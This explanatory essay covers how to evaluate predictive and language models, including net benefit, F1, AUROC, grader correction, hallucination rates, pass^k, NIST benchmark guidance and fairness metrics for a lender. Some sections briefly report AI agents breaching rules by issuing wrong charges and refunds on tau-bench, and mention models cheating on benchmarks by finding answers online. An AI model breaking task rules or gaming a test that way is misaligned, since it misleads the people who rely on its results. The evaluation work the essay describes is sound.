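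Doctors often use a threshold of 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each cancer treated properly. At that threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9, or 0.443. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 434/894 − (460/894)/9, or 0.428.

The difference of about 0.014 is easier to judge as numbers of operations and cancers. Compared with operating aggressively on everyone, ADNEX spares 296 women an unnecessary advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. If avoiding nine unnecessary operations is worth as much as finding one cancer, sparing the 296 women is worth finding about 33 cancers, which leaves a net gain equivalent to about 13. Someone who thinks 20 missed cancers are too many values finding a cancer more highly than the 9-to-1 ratio does,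 which calls for a lower threshold. Clinicians from several countries suggested thresholds from 5% to 40%, and ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or no one across that range.

The 95% interval for the model's net benefit runs from 0.411 to 0.475, which includes the 0.428 for treating everyone. The two may still be distinguishable, because a new sample with more cancers would raise both figures together. To test the difference, an evaluator would need an interval for the difference itself.

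ADNEX ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.911, but its probabilities were too low. There were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recalibrated it with a standard statistical adjustment that changes the probabilities but not the women's ranking.

| Metric | Type | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | Strictly proper | 0.133 | 0.118 |
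| AUROC | Semi-proper | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit at 10% | Semi-proper | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at 10% | Improper | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| F1 at 10% | Improper | 0.818 | 0.756 |

All the strictly proper metrics improved, and most of the improper summary measures got worse. A hospital that chose by accuracy would have kept the version with the wrong probabilities.

Recalibration raised the predicted probabilities, so more women crossed the 10% threshold. The published rates imply that the recalibrated model found 13 more cancers and caused 105 more unnecessary operations, a net increase of 92 errors, which lowers accuracy. But if finding one cancer justifies nine unnecessary operations, as the 10% threshold implies, the 105 operations offset just under 12 of the 13 cancers, and the recalibrated model is slightly better.

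The improvement is small, though, and net benefit hardly changed. The researchers also recalibrated the model on the same 894 women they then tested it on, so the Brier score was almost certain to improve. The experiment is strong evidence against choosing by accuracy at a 10% threshold, but weaker evidence of how much recalibration would help new patients.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the event. They consider the Brier score acceptable but less informative than separate checks of discrimination and calibration. Flores and colleagues rate it more highly, partly because they are choosing between models and a single number is convenient for that. Van Calster and colleagues agree that such scores are more useful for comparing models.

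None of these metrics can show that patients will be better off when doctors use the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a model can have good discrimination and calibration after deployment and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if doctors withheld a treatment from patients with a poor predicted outcome, those patients might do badly because they did not get the treatment, and the prediction would look correct.

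### The dispute over F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, an average that is low if either is low. It equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives and all the errors. The lender's model scores 1,500 / (1,500 + 1,514 + 250), or 0.46. A model that approves everyone scores zero, so F1 avoids the worst fault of accuracy.

That is the main reason *ESR Essentials* strongly recommends F1 over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. Its example is an approved tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs on scans taken for other reasons. The tool finds 94% of the clots and correctly clears 95% of the scans without one, for an accuracy of 95%. In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 63% of its alarms would be false, giving a precision of 37% and an F1 of 53%. The guidance concludes that a hospital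 that had seen these two figures would have known not to deploy the tool.

That conclusion goes too far. The tool would raise fewer than two false alarms for each clot it found. If a radiologist could dismiss a false alarm in a minute and would have missed many of the clots without help, the tool might be well worth having. F1 correctly reveals a problem with the 95% figure, but it can't settle whether to use the tool because it doesn't measure the consequences of the errors.

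Van Calster and colleagues object that F1 leaves out true negatives and depends on which class is called positive. If the lender called repayment the positive class instead of default, the F1 of the same 10,000 decisions would rise from 0.46 to 0.89.

Choosing by F1 can also favor the more expensive model. Suppose a rival supplier offers the lender a model that flags 1,000 applicants, of whom 500 would default. Its precision and true positive rate are both 50%, so its F1 is 0.50, which is higher than that of the lender's model. But it misses 500 defaulters, and its errors cost $5 million, compared with $3.764 million for the lender's model.

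Tuning a model for F1 causes a similar problem. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that for calibrated probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 equals half the maximum F1. If a lender's highest achievable F1 was 0.50, it would refuse applicants with a default risk of 25% or more, however much a default cost. They also showed that a model with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everyone.

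*Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) makes the same complaint about costs for software that detects attacks, and proposes a metric with an explicit cost ratio. It notes that the Matthews correlation coefficient, another popular alternative to accuracy, uses all four counts in the confusion matrix but still treats false positives and false negatives alike.

F1 is most suitable when true negatives can't be meaningfully counted. A program that marks tumours on a scan, for example, has no definite number of places where it correctly marked nothing, so neither its accuracy nor its false positive rate can be meaningfully calculated. *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?* (2025) argues that F1 is rarely the best compromise between precision and recall, but finds that it is the best when the share of true negatives is fixed, which includes detection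 tasks. Van Calster and colleagues also exclude lesion detection from their criticism.

Net benefit is the better choice for loans or diagnoses, where the lender or hospital can count true negatives and estimate costs. Christen, Hand and Kirielle warn in *A Review of the F-Measure* that different measures can lead to very different choices of model. The rival supplier's offer is an example.

### AUROC against the precision-recall area

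A related dispute is over how to evaluate predictions of events much rarer than default. For such events, many researchers replace AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the true positive rate (recall) at every threshold. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) made an influential case for this curve in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, arguing that people tend to misread a low false positive rate on the usual ROC plot when negatives are abundant.

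Suppose 170 of the bank's 100,000 daily transactions are fraudulent. A false positive rate of 1% sounds low, but it produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, so even if the model caught every fraud, about 85% of its alarms would be false. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) explains that AUROC hardly reflects this because it depends on rates and not on the number of errors. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* calls AUROC potentially deceptive in such cases, and *ESR Essentials* prefers the area under the precision-recall curve for rare conditions.

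McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that class imbalance is the wrong reason to choose between the two metrics. They proved that correcting a mistake between neighbours in the ranking raises AUROC by the same amount wherever the mistake occurs, but raises AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, more when it is near the top.

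A model ranks six applicants from highest to lowest predicted risk, and the second and fifth will default. The AUROC is 0.50, and the precision-recall area, calculated as average precision, is 0.45. Moving the first defaulter from second to first raises the AUROC to 0.625, as does instead moving the other defaulter from fifth to fourth. The precision-recall area rises to 0.70 in the first case but only to 0.50 in the second.

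Which behaviour is better depends on the use. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, as when a drug company picks a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where the worst mistake is to rank a cancer far down the list, and for comparing models without a particular use in mind. They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups in which the event is more common.

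A search of more than 1.5 million papers found 424 that claimed the area under the precision-recall curve is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The claim may still be true, but its popularity is weak evidence for it.

*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani et al., 2024) reports simulations in which each model's quality stayed fixed while the share of positives fell from 50% to 10% and then 1%. AUROC stayed the same, but the precision-recall area changed drastically. Comparing precision-recall areas from two hospitals with different prevalences is therefore risky.

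The same study contains the best argument for the other side. At the same point on the ROC curve, with identical true and false positive rates, precision was 0.87 when 10% of cases were positive and 0.39 when 1% were. Richardson and colleagues take this as a sign that AUROC correctly measures the model independently of the population. But a fraud team works with one population, and it matters a lot to its staff whether 13% or 61% of their alarms are false.

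The researchers also concede that AUROC could not distinguish two simulated models that differed greatly among their highest-scoring cases. They suggest calculating the area only up to a false positive rate of 10%, which did distinguish them. Van Calster and colleagues reject such partial areas because a fixed limit on an error rate can imply very different thresholds, and so very different consequences, in different populations.

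People who distrust AUROC mostly want to know what share of alarms will be false. They can get this directly from precision at the threshold the staff will use, whereas the precision-recall area averages precision over many thresholds the staff will never use. Much of the debate between AUROC and the precision-recall area is therefore about the wrong metric. The precision-recall area is a reasonable substitute when a team knows only that it will check a small number of cases. AUROC is safer for comparing how well models discriminate in general, though Van Calster and colleagues point out that even a high AUROC doesn't prove a model is useful.

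Researchers sometimes set a quota without calling it one. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which presents a method for rare events, reports F1 alongside its preferred metric, the area under the precision-recall curve. On a dataset of card payments in which 0.17% are fraudulent, it flags the highest-scoring 0.17%. Because the number of flagged payments equals the number of frauds, precision, recall and F1 are equal, and the reported F1 is the same as precision at K.

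### Predicting amounts and ordering lists

Regression models predict an amount instead of a yes or no. The two usual metrics for them are mean absolute error, which averages the size of the errors, and mean squared error, which squares the errors before averaging them. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the two metrics can favor different forecasts.

Suppose the lender wants to predict its loss on each loan. In a group of ten similar loans, nine lose nothing and one loses $9,000. Predicting $0 for every loan gives a mean absolute error of $900, while predicting $900, the average loss, gives $1,620. Mean squared error reverses the order, because it is lowest when the forecast equals the average. A lender that chose its model by absolute error might set aside nothing for 10,000 such loans and then lose $9 million.

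Absolute error suits forecasts where the typical case matters more than the total, because predicting the median minimises it. Quantile loss can account for errors that cost more in one direction than the other. If running out of cash costs a bank branch three times as much per dollar as holding too much, the branch should stock the amount that demand stays below on 75% of days. That figure comes from 3 / (3 + 1), a calculation much like the one for the lender's threshold.

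For search results and recommendations, the order of the list matters more than the scores. Precision at K ignores order within the first K places, which is fine for a fraud team that will check all 200 cases but not for people who seldom look past the first few results. Normalised discounted cumulative gain gives each relevant result a weight that shrinks with its position, then divides the total by the total for the best possible order. In its standard form, a result in second place counts 63% as much as one in first place, and a result in tenth place 29%. Those weights are a convention, so a company that knows how far down the list its users read should choose weights that reflect this. If users need only one correct answer, such as the address of a particular office, reciprocal rank is simpler. It is 1 if the answer comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/3 if it comes third.

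## Metrics for systems that write text or carry out tasks

The lender can check each loan prediction against whether the applicant later repaid or defaulted. There is no such outcome to check when the lender uses a language model to answer customers' emails. Thousands of differently worded replies would correctly tell a customer whether early repayment carries a fee, and an evaluator needs a way to distinguish them from the wrong ones.

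### Four ways to mark an answer

Exact checks are the most dependable option where possible. A program checks the result rather than the wording, for example by running tests on software that a model wrote. For an agent, a system that carries out tasks such as changing customer records, the program can check the database afterwards. If the lender owes a customer $40, the agent passes when the records show one refund of $40 to the right account and no other changes. Without that last condition, an agent that also closed the account would pass. EnterpriseOps-Gym, a test of office tasks listed with *AA-Omniscience v1.1* on the site of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, marks agents by the final state of the databases.

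The final state doesn't show how the agent reached it. An agent that skipped the identity check would leave the same refund in the database as one that performed it. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (Princeton University researchers, 2026) describes checking the whole transcript as well. A language model compared each transcript with a list of rules and quoted the evidence for any breach. On τ-bench, a customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common breach across the models.

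Comparison with a reference text is easy to automate. Someone writes an ideal answer, and a program measures how much of its wording the system's answer shares. This method can score a wrong answer above a correct one. If the ideal answer is "You can repay the loan early without a fee," the wrong reply "You cannot repay the loan early without a fee" shares eight of the nine words, while the correct reply "There is no charge for paying it off early" shares only one. Word overlap works better when there are few correct ways to word the output, as in transcribing speech.

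People can judge meaning, and a rubric (a written list of criteria) helps them do it consistently. A rubric for the lender's refusal letters might require that each letter give the real main reason and explain how to appeal. Doctors wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations. But a rubric covers only the faults its writers thought of. Version 1.1 of Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark adds a separate check for invented facts, and work that meets every criterion but contains a serious fabrication gets no credit.

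Expert marking is slow and expensive, so many evaluators now use another language model to grade answers. The grader may score each answer against a rubric or choose the better of two answers. It can mark a million answers overnight, but it makes mistakes.

### How an imperfect grader distorts a comparison

Suppose two suppliers offer the lender email assistants, and the lender's grader passes 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones.

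| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 70% | 80% |
| Good replies that pass, as a share of all replies | 63% | 72% |
| Bad replies that pass, as a share of all replies | 6% | 4% |
| Score from the grader | 69% | 76% |

The true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. Assistant A's score is almost right only because the grader's two kinds of error nearly cancel at that success rate. This grader overrates any assistant whose true success rate is below about 67% and underrates any above it.

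Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct such scores with a formula that epidemiologists published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. The lender would use it like this:

1. Staff mark a few hundred replies as good or bad without seeing the grader's verdicts.
2. The grader marks the same replies, which gives its pass rate on good ones and on bad ones.
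3. The lender subtracts the pass rate on bad replies from the grader's score, then divides by the difference between the two pass rates.

For Assistant A, that is (69 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 70%. For Assistant B, it is (76 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 80%. The correction adjusts the score to match the judgment of the people who marked the sample, so if they overlook a mistake in the lender's fee table, the corrected score won't account for it either.

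The number of replies that staff mark limits the precision of the result. If they mark 100 good and 100 bad replies, the margin of error for Assistant A is about 6.8 points either way by Lee and colleagues' formula, however many more replies the grader marks. If staff instead marked 200 random replies and the lender ignored the grader, the margin would be about 6.4 points, so using the grader makes the score for one assistant slightly less precise. The grader is more helpful for comparing two assistants, because an error in either pass rate moves both corrected scores in the same direction.

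That advantage depends on the grader having the same error rates for both assistants. Suppose Assistant A writes so fluently that the grader passes half of its bad replies. Its score rises to 78%, above Assistant B's 76%. If the lender corrects both scores with the original 20% figure, Assistant A's lead widens, with 83% to Assistant B's 80%.

### Recent measurements of grader error

This has happened with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two language models grade answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions whose correct answers were known. Fiedler measures a grader's quality with Youden's J, the difference between its pass rates on good and bad answers. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to whether the answer is correct. The invented grader above has a J of 0.7. The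 real graders ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the subject and which model wrote the answers.

On the biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows the lead that each method reported for it.

| Method | Grader: Mistral Large | Grader: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's verdicts, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Corrected with the same pass rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
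| Corrected with a separate human-marked sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The last row comes from a different formula, PPI++, which starts from the human marks and relies less on the grader when the grader is poor. It put the right model ahead but made the lead about three times too large. In mathematics, where the graders were better and the two models were practically tied, the PPI++ estimate was within about a point of the true difference. The uncorrected verdicts still put Gemma behind by 4 to 5 points, with margins of error that excluded a tie.

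Fiedler's detailed results cover two subjects, and neither grader is among the strongest models now available, so the size of these errors may not carry over to a better grader. The way the correction failed probably does carry over, because the correction divides by J, and dividing by a J of 0.09 multiplies any mismatch by about eleven.

Lee and colleagues tested seven stronger graders, including Claude Opus 4.6, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for a corrected score to beat putting the same effort into human marking alone. Opus came closer than weaker graders, so a newer model might succeed. The task also matters. On another test, AlpacaEval, the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

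The two studies recommend different corrections. Lee and colleagues' formula lets an evaluator mark one sample and reuse it for many systems, even if the new systems give a different share of good answers, but it fails if the grader's error rates change from one system to another. PPI++ needs fresh human marks for each system but is safer when those rates vary. For a lender choosing between two suppliers, separate samples are the better choice because marking 200 replies from each costs little compared with picking the wrong supplier.

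Many evaluators make neither correction. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most either treat the grader's verdicts as the truth or rely on rules of thumb, such as combining the results of several prompts. A buyer who receives a score from a model grader should ask for the grader's pass rates on good and bad answers, measured separately for each system and with margins of error. Fiedler's checklist for published results includes the same figures.

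### Scoring that penalises wrong answers

Accuracy rewards an assistant for guessing instead of answering "I don't know", because a guess may be correct, and a wrong answer scores zero, the same as "I don't know".

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 24 | 2 |
| No answer | 16 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Right minus wrong | 36 | 48 |

Model C has higher accuracy, but Model D scores higher when each wrong answer loses one point. Like the loan threshold, the penalty should depend on the consequences of errors. Model C is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.45 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With a penalty of one point, answering raises the expected score when the model's confidence is above 50%. If telling a customer the wrong fee did nine times as much harm as telling them the right one did good, the assistant should answer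 only when its confidence is at least 90% and otherwise pass the email to a person.

Artificial Analysis uses the one-point penalty in AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test began in November 2025.

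Scores were much higher by autumn 2026. On an earlier version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 67%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score, at 44 against 43, because it gave fewer wrong answers. In October, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both metrics, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly.

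Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and questions it declined. Model C's rate would be 24/40, or 60%, and Model D's 2/50, or 4%. Fable 5.2 answers about four in five questions correctly, but its published scores imply a rate of roughly 57%, which means that when it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer more often than it declines or answers partially.

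Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on the new version, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, is next at 8%. On the earlier version, another tiny model had the lowest rate, 1%. A program that declined every question would score 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy or the net score.

Other companies may calculate a "hallucination rate" differently. Model C's 24 wrong answers are 24% of all questions, 29% of the questions it answered and 60% of those it didn't get right, and a supplier could call any of these its hallucination rate. Published figures can also change quickly. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers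 would be its best estimate of how the available model performs. Neither figure is comparable with those from Artificial Analysis unless OpenAI used the same denominator. A buyer can avoid this problem by asking how many answers were right, wrong, partial and missing.

### One success in eight tries, or eight out of eight

Language models can give different answers to the same request, so a single run of a test is partly luck. Evaluators who run each task several times can report two quite different numbers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each try has an independent 90% chance of success, then for eight tries:

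- pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%
- pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%

Pass@k suits a drafting aid. If a loan officer asks for several versions of a letter and sends the best, one good version is enough. Using the metric assumes the officer can recognise the good version, and it leaves out the time spent reading the others, so k should be the number of drafts people actually read. Where a program can check the work automatically, as with some code, k can be larger.

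An agent that issues refunds unsupervised should be evaluated with pass^k, because each failure reaches a customer. It would need a success rate of about 98.7% on each request to have a 90% chance of handling eight without a mistake. The Princeton researchers make the same distinction, warning that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for assisting people but inadequate for working alone.

Evaluators can't calculate pass^k from the average success rate, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds at half of its tasks and succeeds 80% of the time at the other half. Its average is 90%, but its pass^8 is 58%. A second agent that always succeeds at nine tasks in ten and always fails at the tenth has the same average, but its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 90%. The second agent would suit the lender better, because the lender could learn which requests to send to staff.

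To find out which kind of agent it has, the lender must run each task repeatedly, and at least eight times to estimate pass^8 directly. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models that used twelve reliability metrics. They found that most agents could not distinguish tasks they would complete from ones they would fail. The models date from early 2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a lender shouldn't assume that an agent will ask for help when it needs it.

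### What NIST advises on automated benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so different people can test different systems in the same way. On 30 January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, draft advice on running benchmarks. The advice is voluntary and covers language models and agents. NIST invited comments until 31 March in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and appears not to have issued a later version by early December.

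The draft has three parts. Under the part on objectives, evaluators should write down what they want to measure and how they will use the result, then record whether each benchmark measures that directly or is a proxy. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and less suitable for subjective work or work that people and AI do together. By that standard, the lender could automate its test of refunds but should be more careful with refusal letters.

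In the part on running tests, NIST advises evaluators to choose settings that keep comparisons between models meaningful, imitate real use and control costs. The settings should also guard against cheating, such as a model finding the answers online, so the decision whether to allow internet access is especially important. In the part on reporting, NIST asks for margins of error and for claims that go no further than the test supports. It also suggests publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, transcripts.

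The Princeton researchers consider most of this sound, but say it treats repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They argue that NIST should require repeated runs, because two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. They are right about agents that will act alone, but for a drafting aid the money might be better spent on testing a wider range of tasks.

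In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, built on the draft in its guidance for outside evaluators. *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample and to use the same rubrics and graders for every model. Using the same rubrics and graders is necessary for a fair comparison, but Fiedler's biology results show that a grader can still treat two models very differently.

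### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

People often use benchmark scores to make claims broader than what the test measured. NIST gives the example of claims about "mathematical reasoning" based on accuracy at answering maths problems. A model might get the same score by reasoning or by remembering similar problems.

According to the data company Kili Technology, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found widespread gaps of this kind. The review recommends that benchmark designers define the quality they want to measure and test only that. For example, a maths test that marks down correct answers in the wrong format partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. The review also recommends studying the errors, which would quickly reveal that problem.

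Sometimes a benchmark's answer key is wrong. The Princeton researchers found grading errors in τ-bench that especially distorted measures of how well an agent predicts its own failures. An agent that was confident and correct looked overconfident if the key marked it wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, these scores improved for almost every agent. Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, also needed its marking revised. Version 4.1 has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated checks.

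A model may also score well on a public test because it memorised the questions during training. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models on the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience. The net scores differed by 0.2 points on average and had a correlation of 0.991. This is good evidence that memorising the public questions has not inflated the results, but it doesn't show whether a model that recalls facts about law and medicine will give a bank's customers correct answers.

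The international network warns that evaluators may also drift towards testing qualities that a machine can score easily. FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, partly avoids this by assessing whether a project's maintainer would accept the agent's change, since code can pass every test and still be too messy to accept.

The lender can use a general benchmark to draw up a shortlist. To choose from that shortlist, it should collect a few hundred real emails, remove the personal details and have experienced staff mark each model's replies. The models won't have been trained on those emails, and the correct answers depend on the lender's own fees and rules.

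## Measuring bias between groups

To find out whether its systems are biased, the lender has to count its test results separately for each group of customers. Suppose the 10,000 loan applicants belong to two groups, A and B, such as two ethnic groups or the residents of two regions. The model has no information about group membership, and the lender keeps its 10% threshold for everyone.

| | Group A | Group B |
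|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Would default | 640 | 360 |
| Defaulters refused | 480 | 270 |
| Would repay | 7,360 | 1,640 |
| Good payers refused | 1,104 | 410 |

Default is more than twice as common in group B (18%) as in group A (8%). Lower incomes, bad luck or past discrimination could all explain the difference, and the table doesn't show which does.

### The main group measures

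Most measures of bias take an ordinary metric and require it to be equal in both groups. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists the first four measures below among the most common. The last row adds accuracy for comparison.

| Measure | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 80.2% | 66.0% |
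| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 75% | 75% |
| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 15% | 25% |
| Predictive parity | Precision | 30.3% | 39.7% |
| Equal accuracy | Accuracy | 84.2% | 75.0% |

The model fails four of the five tests. It also fails equalised odds, a popular combination that requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

The failures suggest bias against different groups, even though they are measured on the same 10,000 decisions. Someone from group B who would repay has a 25% chance of refusal, against 15% in group A, so the model looks biased against group B. But 70% of the people it refuses in group A would have repaid, compared with 60% in group B. By that standard, the lender demands stronger evidence before refusing someone from group B, so the model looks biased against group A.

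The metrics' names can also mislead. The model satisfies "equal opportunity", yet good payers in group B have less opportunity to borrow. The term comes from work in which the positive outcome was the desirable one, such as getting a loan. In this example a positive is a refusal, so equal true positive rates only mean that the model refuses the same share of defaulters in each group. A buyer told that a model satisfies equal opportunity should ask what the supplier counted as a positive.

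### Calibration by group

Unlike those five measures, calibration by group doesn't depend on the 10% threshold. It requires predicted probabilities to match observed default rates within each group.

Good calibration overall doesn't guarantee good calibration within each group. Of the 1,000 people who default, 640 are in group A and 360 are in group B. If the predicted risks added up to 700 defaults in group A and 300 in group B, the total would be right, but the model would overestimate risk in group A by about 9% and underestimate it in group B by about 17%. The lender would refuse some applicants in group A whose real risk is below 10% and approve some in group B whose real risk is above 10%.

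Calibration is also easy to satisfy in an unfair way. If the lender assigned everyone in group B the group's average risk of 18%, the predictions would be calibrated, but the lender would refuse all 2,000 people. An evaluator should therefore also check how well the model ranks people by risk within each group.

### Treating similar people alike

In 2012, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed that similar people should receive similar predictions, a standard now called individual fairness. A refused loan applicant, for example, may care less about group averages than about a neighbour with the same finances who got the loan.

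The simplest test is to change the applicant's recorded group, run the model again and see whether the result changes. The lender's model would pass because it doesn't use the group, but it may use a postcode that reveals much the same information. Rountree and colleagues note that leaving out sensitive information doesn't always prevent unfairness and sometimes makes it worse.

A better test would compare each applicant in group B with the ten applicants in group A who have the closest incomes, debts and payment histories. If 66% of group B got a loan but 71% of their matches did, five percentage points of the original 14-point gap would remain between people with similar finances. Averaging over everyone makes this a group measure again, which researchers call conditional statistical parity.

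Somebody still has to decide what counts as similar. If the lender also matched people on postcode, the gap might disappear, but whether that showed fairness or hid discrimination would depend on whether a postcode is a good reason to refuse a loan. This difficulty may explain why so few metrics measure fairness for individuals. *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2025) found 62 fairness metrics in research relevant to medical prediction, and only two were for individuals.

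### Why one model can't pass every test

The lender might hope that a better-designed model would pass all the group tests. Usually none can, and simple arithmetic shows why. Take a group of N applicants with prevalence p:

1. The group has p × N defaulters, so the number of true positives is TPR × p × N, where TPR is the true positive rate.
2. By the definition of precision, there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives for each true positive.
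3. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the number of good payers, (1 − p) × N, gives the false positive rate, or FPR.

The result is:

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × TPR

For group A, this is 0.087 × 2.3 × 0.75, or 15%. For group B, it is 0.220 × 1.52 × 0.75, or 25%.

The first factor depends only on how common default is, and it is two and a half times as large in group B as in group A. If the true positive rate and precision were equal in the two groups, the false positive rate in group B would have to be two and a half times as high. The table shows the results for group B if the lender kept that group's true positive rate at 75% and matched either its false positive rate or its precision to group A's.

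| Group B | False positive rate | Precision | Good payers refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 39.7% | 410 |
| Precision matched to group A | 37.9% | 30.3% | 621 |
| False positive rate matched to group A | 15% | 52.3% | 246 |

All three metrics can be equal across the two groups only if default is equally common in both or the model makes no mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the formula to Alexandra Chouldechova, who published it in 2017. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives the same conflict from Bayes' rule, with creditworthiness as an example.

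The result helped explain a public argument about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, answered that a high rating was about equally likely to be correct for both groups. Because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed, an imperfect tool with equal precision for both could not also have had equal false positive and false negative rates.

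Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in 2016, and *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) gives a shorter, geometric proof. If the lender's model is calibrated, the predicted risks in each group add up to its number of defaulters. Suppose defaulters in both groups have an average predicted risk of 40%. In group A, their risks add up to 256 of the total of 640, which leaves 384 spread over 7,360 good payers, an average of 5.2%. In group B, the remaining 216 is spread over only 1,640 good payers, an average of 13.2%. Good payers in group B therefore get higher predicted risks than those in group A, even though the predictions are right on average in both groups.

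### Replies to the impossibility results

*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes from these proofs that "you can't have it all". Later authors have mostly disputed how much that matters.

Some philosophers argue that not all the measures are requirements of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false positive rates. There is a good case for this view, because a group with more high-risk members will usually have more good payers just above the threshold, so the rates can differ even if the lender treats people with the same risk identically. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrongful unless something justifies it, and argues that unequal calibration is unfair in some situations but not in others. If that is right, an example from the courts can't settle which measure a bank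 should use.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) gives a mathematical reply that is more useful to someone building a model. The proofs that calibration and equal error rates conflict apply when both concern the same output. A lender has two outputs, a probability and a decision, so it can ask for calibrated probabilities and equal error rates in the decisions.

In the last row of the table above, for example, the 516 people the lender would refuse in group B have a real default rate of 52.3%, and the 1,484 it would approve have a rate of 6.1%. Calibrated predictions could produce exactly that result with the current 10% threshold. Precision would still differ between the groups, as the formula requires, but calibration doesn't require equal precision.

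To get there, however, the lender needs a model that separates good and bad risks in group B much better than its current one does. It might build one by collecting better information about those applicants, such as rent payments for people without a credit history. If no such information exists, the lender can equalise the error rates only by changing the thresholds or making its predictions for group A worse.

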